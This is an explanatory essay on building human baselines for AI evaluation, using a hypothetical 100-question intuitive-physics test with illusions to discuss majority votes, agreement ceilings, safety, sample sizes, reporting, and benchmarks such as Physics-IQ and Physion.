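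Adding more raters may not help if they all watch the same misleading video, even though Condorcet's jury theorem is often used to argue that large groups are wise. Under the theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer, and a huge one is almost certain to. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* why huge groups can still be wrong in practice. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in security footage, every juror sees the same misleading evidence, and adding more jurors won't correct the error.

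Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a weaker theorem for a mixture of easy and misleading problems. Larger groups still do better if, for any distance from 50 percent, voters' accuracy is at least as likely to be that far above 50 percent as that far below it. The 100-question test fails this condition. People's accuracy is 30 percent on a fifth of the questions and 70 percent on none of them, so a group of 101 can do worse than a group of five.

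A group vote is still useful for finding errors that most people share. It is a poor baseline for the claim that a system does as well as a typical person, because it combines several people's answers. System A matches individual people exactly, but it would appear almost five points below "human performance" if the baseline came from the votes of groups of five.

### The most agreement a model can reach

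A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, so agreement between people is not a ceiling for a model, although it is often treated as one. In the 100-question test, two people give the same answer 77 percent of the time. A model that always gave the majority's answer would agree with a typical person on 90 percent of the ordinary questions and 70 percent of the illusions, or 86 percent overall. That is the highest agreement a model could reach without information about which person it was being compared with.

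So we should expect another person to score 77 percent, and the maximum is 86 percent. A model that scored 86 percent would predict people's answers better than a person does, but it would be less like an individual because it would never make the occasional slips that people make on easy questions.

Models and people should be compared against the same reference. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of how people and language models label texts, compared models with individual people and with the majority label from three people. The models generally agreed more with the majority. Comparing a model with the majority, but people only with other individuals, would therefore make the model look more humanlike than it is.

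Kang and colleagues avoid this by comparing each person with the majority of the *other* participants. The average kappa was 0.37 when people glimpsed the image before seeing the question, and 0.63 when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Researchers could compare a model's agreement with the majority directly with these figures. A model with a kappa of 0.5 would score above the average participant in the first condition and below the average in the second.

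### Is human accuracy safe enough?

Matching people's accuracy isn't enough to make a system safe, because some mistakes are more harmful than others. Suppose a person and a robot each judge 100 stacks of boxes, half of them stable, and each gets 90 right. The person mistakes ten stable stacks for unstable ones and rebuilds them, while the robot mistakes ten unstable stacks for stable ones, and they fall. People's tendency to judge barely stable stacks unstable lowers their accuracy, but it may prevent accidents.

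The number of decisions matters too. A person who wrongly trusts one stack in 1,000 and judges 20 stacks a day will cause a fall about every 50 days. A fleet of robots with the same error rate that judges 20,000 stacks a day will cause 20 falls a day. For safety, limiting expected harm makes more sense than requiring human accuracy. The limit should be based on the physical ground truth and how people will use the system, and it might be stricter or looser than human performance.

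*Physion* describes it as an open question whether self-driving vehicles and robots need a humanlike understanding of physics to work safely. If they do, developers could use tests that compare systems with people to screen for the more humanlike ones. But sharing people's errors can be a disadvantage, especially when a system's job is to check a person's work.

In the 100-question test, answers that a person and system A agree on are right 86 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a person and system B. B is no more accurate than A, but its mistakes are unrelated to the person's, so its agreement is better evidence that an answer is right. Ranking the systems by accuracy alone would not show B's advantage as a partner. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) criticises the focus on whether AI can beat people at separate tasks.

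### Designing a human baseline

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate general-purpose AI models and concluded that most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. Many included too few people, or gave people and models tasks that were not really the same. Drawing on research on measurement and AI evaluation, they recommended how to design, carry out and report baselines, and condensed their recommendations into a checklist. The same three stages can be applied to the 100-question test.

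The sample for a human baseline should come from the group named in the claim, since "people" could mean adults without physics courses, physics students or warehouse workers. Cowley and colleagues advise against including members of the research team, who may have particular ideas about how to do the task. The task format should also match the claim, because someone can draw a ball's path wrongly and still catch the ball.

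Researchers should put the illusions in a separate set and choose them in advance, using earlier experiments or a different group of people, so that the choice doesn't bias the human score. They should also write new versions of the illusions. Ying and colleagues warn that language models may have seen well-known psychological tests and their answers during training, and the curved tube is at least as well known as many of these.

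A good question for testing a physical illusion is also clearly worded. Ying and colleagues distinguish between questions that are hard to answer from the evidence and questions that people interpret differently. If half the participants describe a dropped ball's path relative to the ground and half relative to the walker, researchers can learn little about their intuitive physics from the disagreement. Researchers can detect this problem in a pilot study by asking participants what they thought the question meant.

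Twenty illusions are enough to distinguish system A from system B, but for little else. If a system gets 6 of 20 right, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 52 percent, so it could have been guessing. With 80 illusions, a score of 30 percent would have a margin of about 10 points either way. This assumes the questions are reasonably varied, since 80 nearly identical tube questions would test only one illusion.

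To show that a question misleads most people, researchers need enough people to answer it. With 50 answers, a question that 30 percent of people get right has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is small enough. Kang and colleagues' online experiment had a median of six answers per question and condition, which would make this hard to show. Even if everyone guessed, there would be about a one-in-three chance that two or fewer of the six were right. Six answers per question can still give a good average over hundreds of questions.

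Cowley and colleagues ran a baseline of this kind for a task in which people and a neural network sorted unfamiliar objects into classes. They used 200 trials, collected 50 answers to each, and kept 134 participants after quality checks. About 10 percent of the trials checked attention or had an obvious answer. The objects were computer-generated nonsense shapes, so that people could not rely on experience.

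Their results show why separate scores are useful. The table gives the accuracy on the hard trials.

| | Class seen in five examples | Class seen in one example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| Neural network | 79.6% | 36.7% |

The network did better than people on the classes with five examples, but only about half as well on the new class. A single average would have depended mostly on how many questions of each kind the researchers included.

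Repeated trials show whether errors are stable. In the 100-question test, participants could answer some of the illusion questions again later in the session, with the picture mirrored so they would be less likely to remember their answers. AI systems need repeats too. When Li and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's answering network eight times from different random starting points, two runs typically gave different answers on about 16 percent of the videos.

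A slider can provide more information than a yes-or-no answer. Ying and colleagues had 117 people rate answers from 0 to 100 and state their confidence separately. In a tower test, people could rate the chance that the tower falls, then how sure they are of that estimate. The second rating would help distinguish someone who is confident that the chance is even from someone who chose 50 because they had no idea.

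**Reporting it.** The results of the 100-question test should include at least:

- the number of people, who they were and how the researchers recruited them;
- separate scores for ordinary questions and illusions, with the spread across individuals;
- any majority-vote score, labelled as a group score, with the number of voters;
- the agreement between one person and the majority of the others, alongside the same figure for the model;
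- confidence intervals that allow for the choice of both people and questions.

The last item matters because testing more people doesn't make up for having few questions. Suppose the share of people who answer correctly has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across illusions. An average over 20 illusions would have a margin of error of about 7 points even if a million people took the test.

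*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires testers to justify summarising human and model performance in different ways, such as using a group vote for people and an average for the model. It also requires them to describe the resources participants could use. On the 100-question test, participants with a calculator or a pencil could work out some answers instead of falling for an illusion.

### Should tests drop the human baseline?

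Researchers who know what really happens in a scene may not need to know what people think will happen. Human scores take time to collect and vary with the participants and the viewing conditions. They can also be the wrong target, as on the illusions, where people scored 30 percent. Ying and colleagues want more human data in tests of human-like thinking, but they accept that copying human errors may be counterproductive where there is a correct answer.

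In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to using human tests on AI. Psychologists design and calibrate a test for a particular human population, so a high score may not mean the same thing for a language model. Sühr and colleagues call for tests developed specifically for AI. Their main targets are tests of traits such as intelligence and personality, so the objection applies less to a question about whether a ball will hit a block. It applies more strongly to the conclusion, drawn from the answer, that the model has "the physics of a five-year-old".

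Physics-IQ compares generated videos with real footage and does not need a human score. Its designers filmed 66 physical experiments twice each, from three angles, and the score depends on where, when and how much things move. According to *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), which introduced the test, a score of 100 percent corresponds to the similarity between the two real recordings. The ceiling therefore allows for some of the natural variation between repeats, although two recordings give only a rough estimate of that variation.

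But ground truth can be faulty too. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked 198 of the recordings and found unclear text descriptions for 69. One described a paintbrush rotating on a rotating platform, when only the paintbrush was rotating. They also found 59 recordings with movement unrelated to the physics being tested, some of which no person or model could have predicted. Correcting these problems and changing the scoring reordered the six video generators they tested. The correlation between the old and new rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.46, which corresponds to reversing about a quarter of the pairwise comparisons.

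People can help find such faults. Rädsch and colleagues say that a person who sees the description and the first frame should be able to predict the outcome with high confidence. This is a sensible check on whether a question contains enough information, as long as researchers don't also require the prediction to be right. Many people would confidently but wrongly predict a curved path for the ball leaving the spiral tube, and the question would still be a good one.

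A sensible prediction can also look wrong when the simulation has an unlikely outcome, as in some of the Physion videos that fooled people. Researchers could rerun the simulation from slightly different starting positions and use the share of runs with each outcome as the ground truth. If 80 percent of the runs end in a fall, "it will probably fall" is the right answer, whatever happened in the original video.

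The other reason to keep human baselines is that accuracy alone is hard to interpret. A score of 75 percent could be poor on a test where nearly everyone gets 95 percent, but impressive on one where physics students get 60. Wei and colleagues argue that users and policymakers need human results to make sense of AI scores. A system meant to predict what people will do has to be compared with human responses, because the correct physical answer doesn't show which way a person will expect a ball to go.

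Cost is a weak reason to omit a human baseline for short physics questions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that detailed human data can be expensive to collect, but Physion's designers paid their 800 participants four dollars each, or $3,200 in total. A baseline of engineers working through hour-long problems would cost far more. In that case, testers could follow *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which allows them to omit a human baseline if they explain why and provide another point of comparison.
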